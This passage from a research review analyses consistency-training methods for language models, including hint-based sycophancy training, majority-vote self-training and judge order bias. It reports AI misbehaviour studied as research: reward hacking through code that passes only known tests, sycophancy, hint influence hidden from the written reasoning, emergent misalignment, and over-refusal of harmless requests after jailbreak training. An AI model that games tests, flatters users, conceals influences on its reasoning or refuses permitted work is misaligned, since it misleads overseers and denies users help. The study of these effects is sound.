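*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) comes closer to the table we need, although it used training on correct answers instead of consistency training. It trained OLMo-2-7B on mathematics problems in Chinese and tested it in Chinese and English. The share of problems the model solved in both languages rose from 46.4% to 79.7%, while the share it solved only in English fell from 35.8% to 9.9%. The share it solved only in Chinese stayed at 3–4%. This strongly suggests that the Chinese answers changed, but the totals don't show each problem's results before and after training.

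Even a complete flip table wouldn't explain why English survived. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* found that when OLMo-7B recalled a fact in another language, it almost always recalled it in English too. So if only one answer is correct, it is usually the English one, which also tends to appear more often in the pretraining text. If the model is also more confident in that answer, then frequency, confidence and correctness all favour English. DCO's formula uses only confidence, but the results don't rule out a separate effect of frequency or of parameters that respond more readily to English.

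The cases where English is weaker are more informative. Before the microeconomics training, Qwen2.5-14B was more accurate in Chinese than in English on anatomy and high-school mathematics. Afterwards, its Chinese accuracy fell by about 3 points in each subject, while its English accuracy rose by about 2. These changes are small enough to be chance, but they are what we would expect if the model replaced some correct Chinese answers with incorrect English ones.

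A model can also be confident when it is wrong. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measured how often models gave wrong answers in strongly confident wording. GPT-4o's rate was 18% in Mandarin and 11% in English. Confident wording is not the same as a high token probability, but if credences follow the same pattern, multiplying the two distributions would sometimes favour a confident error.

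A better test would select questions that the model answers differently in two languages and less confidently in English, such as questions about facts that Chinese text covers more thoroughly. If fine-tuning usually changed the English answers to these questions, confidence would explain the changes better than language.

### Answers that should differ between languages

Some answers should depend on the language of the question. When someone asks for the emergency number, for example, a model might reasonably infer the country from the language (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025, *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*). Han, Agrawal and Briakou tested four methods of aligning languages in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, using questions about general knowledge and local customs. They removed phrases such as "in Greece" from the questions about customs.

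All four methods improved average accuracy on general knowledge and reduced it on local questions. One of them, which trains the model to prefer answers in the language of the question, gained 1.9 points on general knowledge and lost 3.4 on local questions. Two answers that give different emergency numbers can both be correct if they refer to different countries, so making them match would introduce an error.

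A designer can also make a model's English answers follow its answers in another language. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, 2026) used DPO to train Gemma 3 12B to answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Many of the questions had several valid answers, such as the nationality of someone with two citizenships. The English answers moved closer to the target language's in all nine test conditions, but the change was statistically significant in only two. Asking the model to take the perspective of someone from the target culture worked better overall, without changing any parameters.

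## The same question with a leading hint, or with its options reordered

A designer can rarely tell from the wording alone which of two conflicting answers to keep, but a leading hint in one of the questions often makes the choice clear. Suppose a model answers yes when a user asks whether Lisbon is farther west than Dublin, but no when the user adds "I'm fairly sure it isn't". The user's opinion has no bearing on where the cities are, so the answer to the plain question is usually the better one to keep. Researchers call the tendency to adopt a user's opinion sycophancy.

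Two-sided training could keep the wrong answer here. Suppose the correct answer is "yes", and the model's credence in it is 0.90 without the hint. If the hint lowers the log-odds by 5, that credence falls to 0.06. The model is then more confident in "no" with the hint than in "yes" without it, so all three two-sided losses in the earlier calculation would keep "no". Users who never gave a hint would then get the wrong answer too. Some consistency methods have increased models' agreement with users' errors.

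### Copying the plain answer

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), described earlier, avoids this problem by using the plain answer as a fixed target. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the method. If y is the original model's response to a plain prompt x, and x̃ is the same prompt with a hint, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy,

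L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x̃, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), with y drawn from π₀(· | x),

where π₀ is the original model, π is the model in training and yₜ is the response's t-th token. Nothing in the loss depends on whether y is correct.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on 10,000 such pairs in which the user suggested an answer. They also trained a control model on plain prompts and its own responses to them. They then tested both on new questions with hints that always favoured a wrong answer. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model chose that answer with the hint than without it. For the "Are you sure?" and order tests, it shows how often the answer changed.

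| Influence on the answer | Before | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Prompt includes a wrongly answered example | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two options changes | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of all eight influences not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

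The control accounts for 7 of the 20 points gained on the trained hint, and the rest came from pairing hinted prompts with plain answers. The benefit also extended to most of the other influences, but not to the order of options or to paraphrases. When Chua and colleagues asked each question in ten wordings, the answers varied slightly more after training than before, and the control showed the same increase. Training a model to ignore one irrelevant feature of a prompt may therefore leave it just as sensitive to another.

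Accuracy on plain questions fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, compared with 61.1% in the control, so BCT had little net effect on the side it held fixed. These are averages over eight fine-tuning runs, so they don't show whether different runs kept the same answers.

### Copying the internal state

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with a method that acts on a model's internal activity. Each layer of a language model adds its results to a running list of numbers for every token, known as the residual stream. Activation consistency training (ACT) makes these numbers on the hinted prompt resemble those on the plain one. Its loss is

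L = average over t and l of ‖hₜ,ₗ(x̃) − h⁰ₜ,ₗ(x)‖²,

where hₜ,ₗ is the residual stream at token t after layer l, and h⁰ comes from the original model. The gradient doesn't pass through h⁰, so the plain side supplies a fixed target, as in BCT. The average covers only the tokens at the end of the two prompts that match exactly. Training on all positions made the model's behaviour unstable.

The table gives the share of questions on which each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, followed by its accuracy on the same kind of questions without a hint.

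| Model | Avoids suggestion: before | BCT | ACT | Plain accuracy: before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

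BCT and ACT had similar effects on answers but worked differently inside the model. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the activations on the two prompts further apart, while ACT hardly improved the loss that BCT minimizes. Fine-tuning can therefore preserve the same side of a contradiction through different internal changes.

ACT also achieved only part of the improvement that matching activations can produce. When Irpan and colleagues first replaced Gemma 2 2B's activations on the hinted prompt with those from the plain one, without any training, the model avoided the wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. ACT raised the figure from 49% to 64%, about two fifths of that improvement.

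### What happens when the plain answer is wrong

If the model wrongly says that Lisbon is east of Dublin and a user correctly disagrees, BCT trains the model to repeat its error.

In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) give an example that appears to show such copying. Their training data include a question about what a lighter object hue can lead to, with a hint favouring option D, "ability to see yourself in it better". They built the dataset so that every hint would favour a wrong answer, but the model also chose D without the hint, so D became the training target. Unless the dataset mislabels D as wrong, the training reinforced an error that the model and the user shared.

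The same dataset repeats such errors. It contains 14,222 hinted prompts made from 4,998 questions, usually one for each wrong option. A wrong answer to a plain question can therefore become the target for about three hinted prompts. Han and colleagues didn't remove pairs whose plain answer was wrong.

An evaluation that uses only wrong hints would reward a model for learning that the option a user suggests is usually wrong. Chua and colleagues chose the suggested option at random during training to avoid teaching this rule, but their tests used only wrong suggestions. A fuller test would include correct hints and separate the questions the model answered correctly without a hint from those it got wrong. This would show whether the model had become too reluctant to accept a correction.

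Designers can also check the fixed side before training. Irpan and colleagues did this for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse, for example by presenting it as fiction. They kept only cases in which the model refused the plain request and complied with the jailbreak. They warn that without this filter, the method could make a model consistently unsafe.

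The filter ensured that the refusal was the right side to keep, but training still changed how the model handled harmless requests. After BCT, Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with 2.9% of the jailbreaks in one test, down from 67.8%, but it also answered only 73% of a set of harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, down from 98%. After ACT, it answered 95% of the harmless requests but still complied with 52% of the jailbreaks.

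### Training on the model's own hinted answers

On-policy consistency training, the method that Han and colleagues introduced, keeps the original model as a fixed teacher but doesn't ask the new model to copy a stored response. The model in training sees the hinted prompt and writes its own response. The teacher, which sees only the plain prompt, then assigns a probability to each token of that response. The difference at token t is

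δₜ = log π(yₜ | x̃, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log π₀(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Training lowers this difference in log-probability, so the model becomes less likely to write tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. The average difference is the KL divergence from the model's distribution to the teacher's.

Suppose the plain credence in yes is 0.90 and the hinted one is 0.06, as before, for a yes/no question. In the first step, BCT's cross-entropy on sampled plain answers pushes the hinted log-odds up by 0.90 − 0.06, or 0.84. The KL divergence pushes them up by 0.06 × 0.94 × 5, or about 0.27, because its gradient shrinks when the hinted answer is confident. Both methods would eventually bring the hinted credence to 0.90.

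BCT and on-policy training can produce different credences if BCT copies only the most probable answer. Han and colleagues used BCT this way in their sycophancy comparison, recording one response per question with random sampling turned off. A model whose credence in "yes" is 0.55 without the hint would then always supply "yes" as the training target, and BCT would push its credence with the hint towards 1. On-policy training would stop at 0.55, preserving the model's uncertainty as well as the answer it favours.

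Han and colleagues tested three models on 2,000 questions, each with three versions of the hint, one for every wrong option. The table shows how often the models chose the hinted option. The figures for plain prompts are the rate on hinted prompts minus the reported effect of the hint.

| Model | Hinted: before | BCT | On-policy | Plain: before | BCT | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5% | 12.9% | 8.6% | 6.2% | 6.3% | 6.1% |
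| Nemotron-30B | 18.8% | 12.0% | 8.9% | 5.5% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9% | 8.7% | 6.7% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 5.5% |

The results of on-policy training are good evidence that it changed the hinted answers. The rate on hinted prompts fell by 4 to 10 points, while the rate on plain prompts changed by at most 0.2 points. Because the test covers every wrong option once, three times the plain rate gives the share of plain questions answered incorrectly. That share was about 16–19% before and after training. The method brought the hinted answers closer to the plain ones without correcting the plain ones, as its design implies.

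These rates still don't separate flips by direction. Han and colleagues measured how often each model gave the same answer to both prompts. For Qwen3-8B, BCT raised this agreement only from 84.3% to 84.6%, although the model chose the hinted option less often, so new disagreements must have replaced most of those that training removed. On-policy training raised agreement to 89.5%.

On-policy training can also weaken other abilities. After training against jailbreaks, gpt-oss-20b's score on a mathematics test fell from 90.6% to 6.8% under BCT but only to 88.4% under on-policy training. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 80.8% to 57.4% under BCT and 59.2% under on-policy training. BCT used a learning rate ten times as high in these runs, so it is hard to attribute the difference in gpt-oss-20b to the loss function alone.

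### Matching only how often an answer occurs

Rate-matching consistency training, another method from 2026, fixes much less. It samples many responses to the plain and hinted prompts and calculates how often each prompt produces the hinted option, with rate r for the plain prompt and s for the hinted one. If s is greater than r, responses that choose the option lose reward and the others gain it, in proportion to the gap. The training aims to minimize (s − r)², which is the first loss in the earlier calculation with one side held fixed.

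The reward does not constrain the model's reasoning or wording, whereas BCT trains a model to copy responses to prompts without a hint, which don't mention one. In tests on two small models, BCT made them mention hints less often, even when a hint had changed their answer. Rate matching reduced the influence of hints about as much, but the models largely continued to mention them. A developer reading the reasoning of a model trained with rate matching would therefore be more likely to notice when a hint still changes its answer.

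However, a model can choose the hinted option equally often with and without the hint, even though its usual answers to the two prompts contradict each other. Suppose the hint favours option B. The model might choose A in 90% of responses and B in 10% without the hint, then C in 90% and B in 10% with it.

Which side can move also depends on the version of the method. The tests trained only the hinted responses, using the plain prompt's rate as the target. That rate comes from the model being trained, so it could change through shared parameters unless the designer adds a reward for keeping it at its original value. Another version would train both sides by pulling their rates towards the average, which could let the hint influence plain answers again.

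### Political pairs without a neutral prompt

When a question contains a leading hint, the answer can be compared with the answer to the same question without it, but some contradictions have no such neutral version. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, studied differences in how models treat the political left and right. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a sweeping critique of Christianity but began its answer to the same request about Islam by refusing a "blanket attack". Neither reply is a neutral standard for the other, so a model could become consistent by criticizing both religions freely or by being equally cautious about both.

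Their political consistency training scores replies against a standard that doesn't depend on comparing the pair, and uses about 500 prompts for each of two rewards. The first reward covers requests such as "Tell me how good/bad X is", where X is a policy, movement or person associated with one side. A judge model scores each reply for helpfulness, with lower rewards for refusals and heavy hedging. Making both replies helpful therefore earns more reward than making both evasive.

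The second reward covers open requests of the form "Tell me about X". Before training, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes two reference replies for each topic, one with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a right-wing slant. The judge rates each new reply from 1 (like the left-wing reference) to 5 (like the right-wing one). A rating of 3 earns 4 points, 2 or 4 earns 2 points, and 1 or 5 earns 1 point. The program multiplies these points by 3 if the reply is substantive, by 1 if it is fence-sitting, and by 0 if it is broken.

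A balanced, substantive reply therefore earns 12 points, a substantive reply with a moderate slant earns 6, and a balanced but evasive reply earns 4. The reward thus penalizes a moderate slant less than evasion. Unlike the consistency function φ described earlier, it scores each reply separately, without comparing the replies to a pair. The replies should still be consistent if both meet the same standard.

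Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and compared its replies on 50 opposing pairs of topics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. A different judge, GPT-5.5, scored how similarly the model framed the two sides. This score rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and average helpfulness rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. Three other judges gave framing scores of 17–23% before training and 45–60% after it, so the improvement doesn't depend on the choice of judge.

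These totals don't show whether replies about left-wing or right-wing topics changed more. Both sides must have ended up with helpful replies, because the test contains equal numbers of each and an overall average of 95.1% means neither side can average below 90.2%. But the overall average before training was 51.6%, so the two sides could have started far apart or close together.

In a separate test, Phan and colleagues asked the model to choose between US policy proposals and placed its preferences on an axis derived from simulated preferences of politicians, with Joe Biden at −9.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7. Training moved the model from −8.1 to −5.0, towards the centre but still on the Democratic side. This suggests that some left-leaning preferences changed or weakened, but we can infer little from it about the replies to the 50 pairs.

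The target also depends on the reference replies. If the left reference were mild and the right one extreme, the midpoint would lie to the right of a fair balance. Phan and colleagues checked that the references differed clearly and leaned in the requested directions, and 97.6% of Gemini's pairs passed. They didn't measure whether the two were equally far from the centre. Even a true midpoint isn't necessarily correct or widely accepted, as they acknowledge about policy preferences.

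They suggest a similar approach to sycophancy, with one reference reply that flatters the user and another that contradicts the user. Such training wouldn't need a plain answer as its target, but its result would depend on how the designer defined the midpoint between flattery and contradiction.

### Two options in either order

The order of options also has no neutral version, because a prompt has to put one option first. Chua and colleagues give this as a reason why BCT can't directly address order. This matters for judge models, which are used to choose the better of two responses. If a judge model picks whichever response comes first, reversing the order changes its choice.

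Let c be the log-odds that the judge prefers response A because of its content, and d the extra log-odds that a response gains from coming first. The judge's log-odds for A are then c + d when A comes first and c − d when it comes second. If c is 0.4 and d is 1.5, the judge's credence in A is 0.87 when A comes first and 0.25 when it comes second, so the two verdicts conflict. A consistency loss could reduce this conflict.

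The squared log-odds loss would bring both log-odds to their average, c. The effect of position cancels, so the judge prefers A in either order with a credence of 0.60. The more confident verdict survives, and here there is a good reason for that, because content and position agree on it. The cancellation depends on position having the same effect in both orders, and it does not correct any error in c.

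Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained judge models on both orders of each pair of responses, but rewarded correct verdicts rather than agreement between the orders. They knew which response was better because they had deliberately created the worse one or selected a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. One version rewarded the judge for each correct verdict, and another only when it was correct in both orders.

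The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 12,700 pairs of responses. The shares in the last two columns follow from the reported accuracy in each order and the share of pairs that the judge got right in both orders.

| Judge | Right in both orders | Right in only one | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.2% | 48.4% | 21.4% |
| Trained on one random order | 38.3% | 39.3% | 22.4% |
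| Trained on both orders | 39.1% | 39.4% | 21.5% |
| Trained on both, with reward only if both are right | 43.9% | 28.8% | 27.3% |

Adding the second order made almost no difference on this test. Requiring both verdicts to be correct had a much larger effect. Compared with ordinary training on both orders, it reduced the share right in only one order by 10.6 points and raised the share right in both by 4.8 points, but it also raised the share wrong in both by 5.8 points. Average accuracy hardly changed.

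The calculation suggests why this can happen even though the reward never favours agreement on a wrong verdict. A judge that prefers the worse response for its content is still right in one of the two orders if it strongly prefers whichever response comes first. Training that weakens this position preference can therefore make the judge wrong in both orders.

The reward also has little effect on pairs that the judge usually gets wrong in both orders. Let u and v be the judge's probabilities of being correct in the first and second orders. The expected reward is uv, and its gradient with respect to the first verdict's log-odds is v · u(1 − u). If both probabilities are 0.1, this gradient is 0.009, compared with 0.09 when each verdict is rewarded separately. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, the gradient is nine times as large for the verdict that is usually wrong as for the one that is usually right.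 This reward is therefore better suited to correcting a contradiction than a consistent error.

On another test, JudgeBench, training seems to have reversed the effect of position instead of removing it. Before training, the model's accuracy was 67.4% in one order and 42.3% in the other. After training with the stricter reward, it was 52.3% and 64.6%. The order with the higher accuracy also differed between the two simpler training versions. Which order training favors therefore looks partly arbitrary, but JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, and confirming this would require repeated runs.

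Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge that scores each response in a separate prompt. Order can't affect these scores, so there is no contradiction to repair. The 8-billion-parameter version ranked 53.8% of the pairs correctly, gave equal scores to 9.4%, and ranked the remaining 36.8% incorrectly. This again shows that a judge can make many errors even when order has no effect.

### Conflicting examples taught in sequence

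Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders of a pair into the same training batch, so neither came later in training. If a model instead learns conflicting statements one after the other, their order can determine which one it keeps.

Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.5 for "yes" on a question about Lisbon, and gradient descent trains a single log-odds value with cross-entropy and a learning rate of 0.1. After 1,000 steps on "yes", the probability of "yes" is 0.99. After another 1,000 steps on "no", it falls to 0.01. Reversing the two stages gives a final probability of 0.99, while shuffling the same 2,000 examples keeps it near 0.5.

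After 1,000 training steps on "yes", only 56 steps on "no" bring the credence back to 0.5. As the model becomes confident in "yes", further examples of "yes" have little effect, while each example of "no" produces a large gradient. The later answer is fragile for the same reason, since about 56 more steps on "yes" would undo it.

If the two statements use different wordings, the later one may change the model's answer only under its own wording. Suppose the first stage teaches "yes" under one wording and the second teaches "no" under another, with a gradient cosine of 0.6 between them. The credence in "yes" ends at 0.01 under the second wording but is still 0.55 under the first, so training has created a contradiction. With a cosine above about 0.62, the answer under the first wording also changes to "no".

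Two results described earlier are partly consistent with these findings. Betz and Richardson's models eventually accepted a new sentence that contradicted a unanimous belief, and some edited facts disappeared after fine-tuning on other data.

Neither of these experiments taught the same two statements in both orders, so they can't separate the advantage of coming later from the effects of the new statement's content or the amount of training it received. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same examples, with the stages reversed for one copy, then continue training both on unrelated text. If the later statement survived in both copies, order would explain the result, and the further training would show how long the advantage lasted.

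## Training on answers that agree across samples

A model can contradict itself when sampled twice on the same prompt. Many training methods use this variation to produce their own labels. They sample several answers to a question, keep those that agree or score best, and fine-tune the model on them.

Suppose a model answers yes to a question in 60% of samples and no in the rest. In a vote among nine samples, yes wins if it appears at least five times, which has a probability equal to the sum of C(9, k) · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4⁹⁻ᵏ for k from 5 to 9, or about 0.73. If the model is then trained on the winning answers and learns to answer yes as often as yes wins, its rate of yes rises from 60% to 73%. A second round raises it to 94%, and a third to over 99.9%. Training on a single random sample would leave the rate at 60% on average, so the increase comes from the vote.

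The calculation is the same whichever answer is correct. If the correct answer is no, the share of correct answers falls from 40% to 27%, then to 6%, and then below 0.1%. Taking more samples makes this worse, since yes wins 85% of majority votes with 25 samples and about 98% with 101. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, formally separate the error from drawing too few samples, which shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows, from the error caused by a wrong majority, which doesn't shrink. A model generally can't detect a wrong majority without outside information.

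### Agreement between giving an answer and checking it

An early version of this approach compared two different tasks. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) give an example from September 2023, when ChatGPT correctly answered 15 to "what is 7+8?" but called "7+8=15" false. They call the first kind of prompt a generator and the second a validator. A validator that approved everything would never contradict the generator, so they sometimes asked the generator for a wrong answer, or shuffled the options the validator had to choose from. GPT-4's two responses were consistent 76% of the time.

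The training method discards every contradictory pair and fine-tunes the model on both halves of the consistent ones. The model is never shown a corrected contradiction, so it has to generalize from cases where its answers were already consistent. Over three rounds, the average consistency of Alpaca-30B, an open model, rose from 65% to 94% across six tasks. Training on the unfiltered pairs instead resulted in 63%.

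Filtering improves the labels if the generator and validator make different mistakes. Suppose the generator is right 66% of the time and the validator 72%, with independent errors on a yes/no question. Both are right in 47.5% of cases and both are wrong in 9.5%, so 83% of the agreeing pairs are right. On the arithmetic task, Alpaca-30B's generator and validator had these accuracies before filtering, and 83% and 91% afterwards. If they tended to make the same mistakes, agreement would be much weaker evidence of correctness.

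The weaker side usually changed more. The validator improved from 65% to 70% in question answering and from 75% to 85% in rewriting text to a given style, while the generator did no better in either task than with unfiltered training. Li and colleagues suggest that when one side is much stronger, the consistent pairs mainly reflect that side's performance.

However, a strong validator did not reliably keep the generator's accuracy from falling. In a task where the model had to change one number in an equation, the validator started at 97% accuracy. The generator improved from 44% to 63% in the first round but fell back to 48% by the third, while consistency was 97% in both the second and third rounds. The validator still scored 96% on its own test, so it was probably accepting many of the generator's wrong answers.

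### Majority votes as labels

By 2025, researchers were using votes among a model's sampled answers as rewards in reinforcement learning. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the model's most frequent answer becomes the label, and responses that match it earn a reward. The labels change as the model's votes change.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) derives the effect of rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority vote among its own samples. Let β be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. Fully optimizing the vote reward multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). A real training step achieves only part of that increase, but if the same answer keeps winning the vote, its probability converges to 1. The side of the contradiction that survives is then the answer that was most common at the start,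 even if its lead was small.

They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, and compared its answers before and after. The reward in this test was based on confidence instead of votes, and their theory predicts that the two have similar effects. On 22 problems, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The count would not show a change from one wrong answer to another.

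On a set of about 17,000 problems, training on answers chosen by vote at first worked as well as training on correct answers. Later, the vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. He and colleagues adjusted the training settings to delay this collapse, but even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Training sets of 128 problems or fewer avoided collapse in runs of 600 steps, perhaps because they changed the model less overall.

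Other experiments also found that greater agreement did not reliably bring greater accuracy. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) trained an image-reading model on its own majority answers about charts. In all five runs, accuracy on chart types left out of training fell by 8 to 19 points, while the model became more confidently self-consistent on them. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), training on majority-vote labels raised agreement faster than training on correct labels did, without a matching gain in accuracy. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities were much more common on hard questions, which makes this kind of training riskier there.

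Sometimes the model ends up giving neither of its original answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows a Qwen model after 846 steps of vote training on science questions. Asked how much sucrose a solution needs, the model calculated the correct 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a question about the maximum speed of a wheel. Every sample agreed, so the model earned the full reward on both questions. This is an extreme case of arbitrary repair, because the final answer has nothing to do with the question.

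One proposed remedy is to require agreement across rephrased questions as well as repeated samples. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), this kept the accuracy of the votes stable in three Qwen models, while it fell sharply under ordinary majority voting. But a model that always answered 0 would also agree with itself across rephrasings, so the extra requirement can't rule out this kind of collapse.

### How a wrong majority can be corrected

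The theorem treats each question separately, although a model uses the same parameters to answer all of them. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that, at typical batch sizes, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The other questions in the batch accounted for the rest, so they could outweigh one wrong label.

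Label errors affect the direction of the expected update more when they share a pattern, because unrelated errors largely cancel out. Wilson and colleagues changed some of the correct labels and measured the cosine between the resulting expected update and the one from unchanged labels. When they changed 20% of the labels at random, the cosine stayed at about 1. When they changed the same share by a common rule based on response length, it fell to 0.29. At about 30%, the rule-based errors slightly reversed the direction, with a cosine of −0.13.

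The errors from majority voting behaved like the random errors. Wilson and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own majority answers for 20 steps, then compared its majority answers before and after training on 134 hard problems that it hadn't trained on. Of the 66 majority answers that had been wrong, 13 became right, about three times as many as resampling alone would change. Only about 3 of the 68 right ones became wrong. A model's most common answer to a question can therefore change if training on other questions improves its general method.

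Across a larger set of 500 problems, vote training raised the accuracy of the majority answer from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on correct labels raised it to 84.5%. These runs were also short, so they don't contradict the later collapse that He and colleagues found.

### Seven methods applied to models trained to misbehave

A wrong answer to a mathematics problem may be an isolated mistake, but a model can also have a bad habit that affects many answers. Africa and Mani tested what consistency training does to such habits. They first fine-tuned open models to show one of four kinds of misbehaviour:

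- **Reward hacking:** exploiting the way a task is scored, for example by writing a program that only works on the known test cases.
- **Sycophancy:** confirming a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors.
- **Emergent misalignment:** giving harmful answers on many subjects after training on risky financial advice.
- **Spurious correlation:** judging a restaurant review to be positive because it mentions the ambiance.

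They planned 108 such models, with five random seeds per behaviour for each of five base models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and one seed per behaviour for each of two 70-billion-parameter models.

Africa and Mani then compared the rate of misbehaviour before and after seven kinds of consistency training. Two were BCT and ACT, the hint-based methods described earlier. The other five create new labels from the model's own responses:

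- **Self-confidence** samples three responses and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token.
- **Diverse decoding** generates three responses with different search procedures and uses a separate model to choose the best.
- **Multi-view consistency** asks for a plain answer, a step-by-step answer and one in a structured data format. It keeps the plain answer if it agrees with at least one of the others.
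- **Self-refinement** asks the model to improve its own draft.
- **Self-rewarding** asks the model to score its response from 0 to 5 and adds the score to the label.

The table shows the share of runs in which misbehaviour fell, with the average change in percentage points in brackets. Greedy self-training is a control that takes one response with random sampling turned off and doesn't score or filter it.

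| Method | Reward hacking fell | Sycophancy fell |
|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | 44% (−2.8) | 12% (+4.2) |
| Diverse decoding | 80% (−27.7) | 42% (−1.7) |
| Multi-view consistency | 44% (−2.0) | 20% (+4.2) |
| Self-refinement | 80% (−11.6) | 24% (+7.8) |
| Self-rewarding | 40% (−1.5) | 24% (+6.0) |
| ACT | 100% (−55.2) | 10% (+18.8) |
| BCT | 95% (−48.5) | 35% (+10.0) |
| Greedy self-training (control) | 70% (−7.1) | 30% (−0.7) |

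Across the seven methods, reward hacking fell in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%. Sycophancy fell in only 25%, and spurious correlation fell in 50%, the rate expected by chance. The result for reward hacking depends heavily on the method, since three of the seven reduced it in fewer than half of their runs.

The largest falls in hacking also call for caution, since a loss of general ability may explain why some models stopped. After ACT and BCT, the models averaged 28% and 26% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. After the five label-generating methods, they averaged 52–53%.

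The training also raised the average score for compliance with harmful requests on a separate test from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. A method can therefore reduce the misbehaviour it was tested on and still make the model less safe in other ways.

### Selection or self-generated labels

Africa and Mani expected the choice among samples to explain these effects. They proved that if the probability of misbehaviour never decreases as a response's score rises, choosing the highest-scoring of k independent samples produces misbehaviour at least as often as sampling once, and the rate never falls as k grows. If the probability never increases with the score, choosing this way produces misbehaviour at most as often as sampling once, and the rate never rises as k grows.

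For example, suppose 80% of the responses in the higher-scoring half are sycophantic, as are 40% of those in the lower half. A response chosen at random is then sycophantic 60% of the time. The highest-scoring of three random responses comes from the higher half with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875, so it is sycophantic 0.875 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.4, or 75% of the time. Selecting by the score would therefore strengthen sycophancy even if the score measured only fluency or confidence.

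In the experiments, however, η was mostly flat. In one typical case, the rate of reward hacking stayed between 47% and 56% from the lowest-scoring responses to the highest. The number of candidates didn't have the predicted effect either. When Africa and Mani varied it for three methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a single candidate reduced reward hacking more than sixteen did under every method.

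Greedy self-training, which uses self-generated labels without choosing among candidates, reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, about as often as the better selection methods. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on self-generated labels. Selection may still help, because diverse decoding reduced reward hacking significantly more than the control.

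The source of the labels also mattered. Replacing half of them with responses from the original 8-billion-parameter model reduced reward hacking further, but using responses from a stronger 70-billion-parameter model almost eliminated the improvement. Better labels would not be expected to have that effect. Africa and Mani suggest that the effect depends on how the labels as a whole differ from the model's usual responses, though they leave the exact cause open.

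They do think selection contributes to the rise in sycophancy, because greedy self-training left the average rate almost unchanged, but the evidence for this is weaker. Self-refinement and self-rewarding raised sycophancy more than the other label-generating methods, although neither selects among candidates. Diverse decoding, which does select among them, lowered the average slightly. In direct comparisons, only multi-view consistency raised sycophancy significantly more than the control did.

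The control also involves some selection. If a model gives a particular one-word answer 60% of the time, the control would use that answer as the label every time. Training on one random sample would be a cleaner control because it preserves the original frequencies on average.

### Does the more stable behaviour survive?

Africa and Mani propose that consistency training strengthens behaviour that stays the same across samples and suppresses behaviour that varies. To test this, they compared the labels that 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models produced for identical prompts. The KL divergence between the two models was about ten times higher for reward hacking than for sycophancy. The sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, while the reward hacks took many forms.

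This fits the arithmetic at the start of the section. A habit that appears in most samples will usually win a vote, while rare tricks will split the vote. It also fits the results of Wilson and colleagues, because agreeing with the user is an error that many prompts share, so it would add up across a batch.

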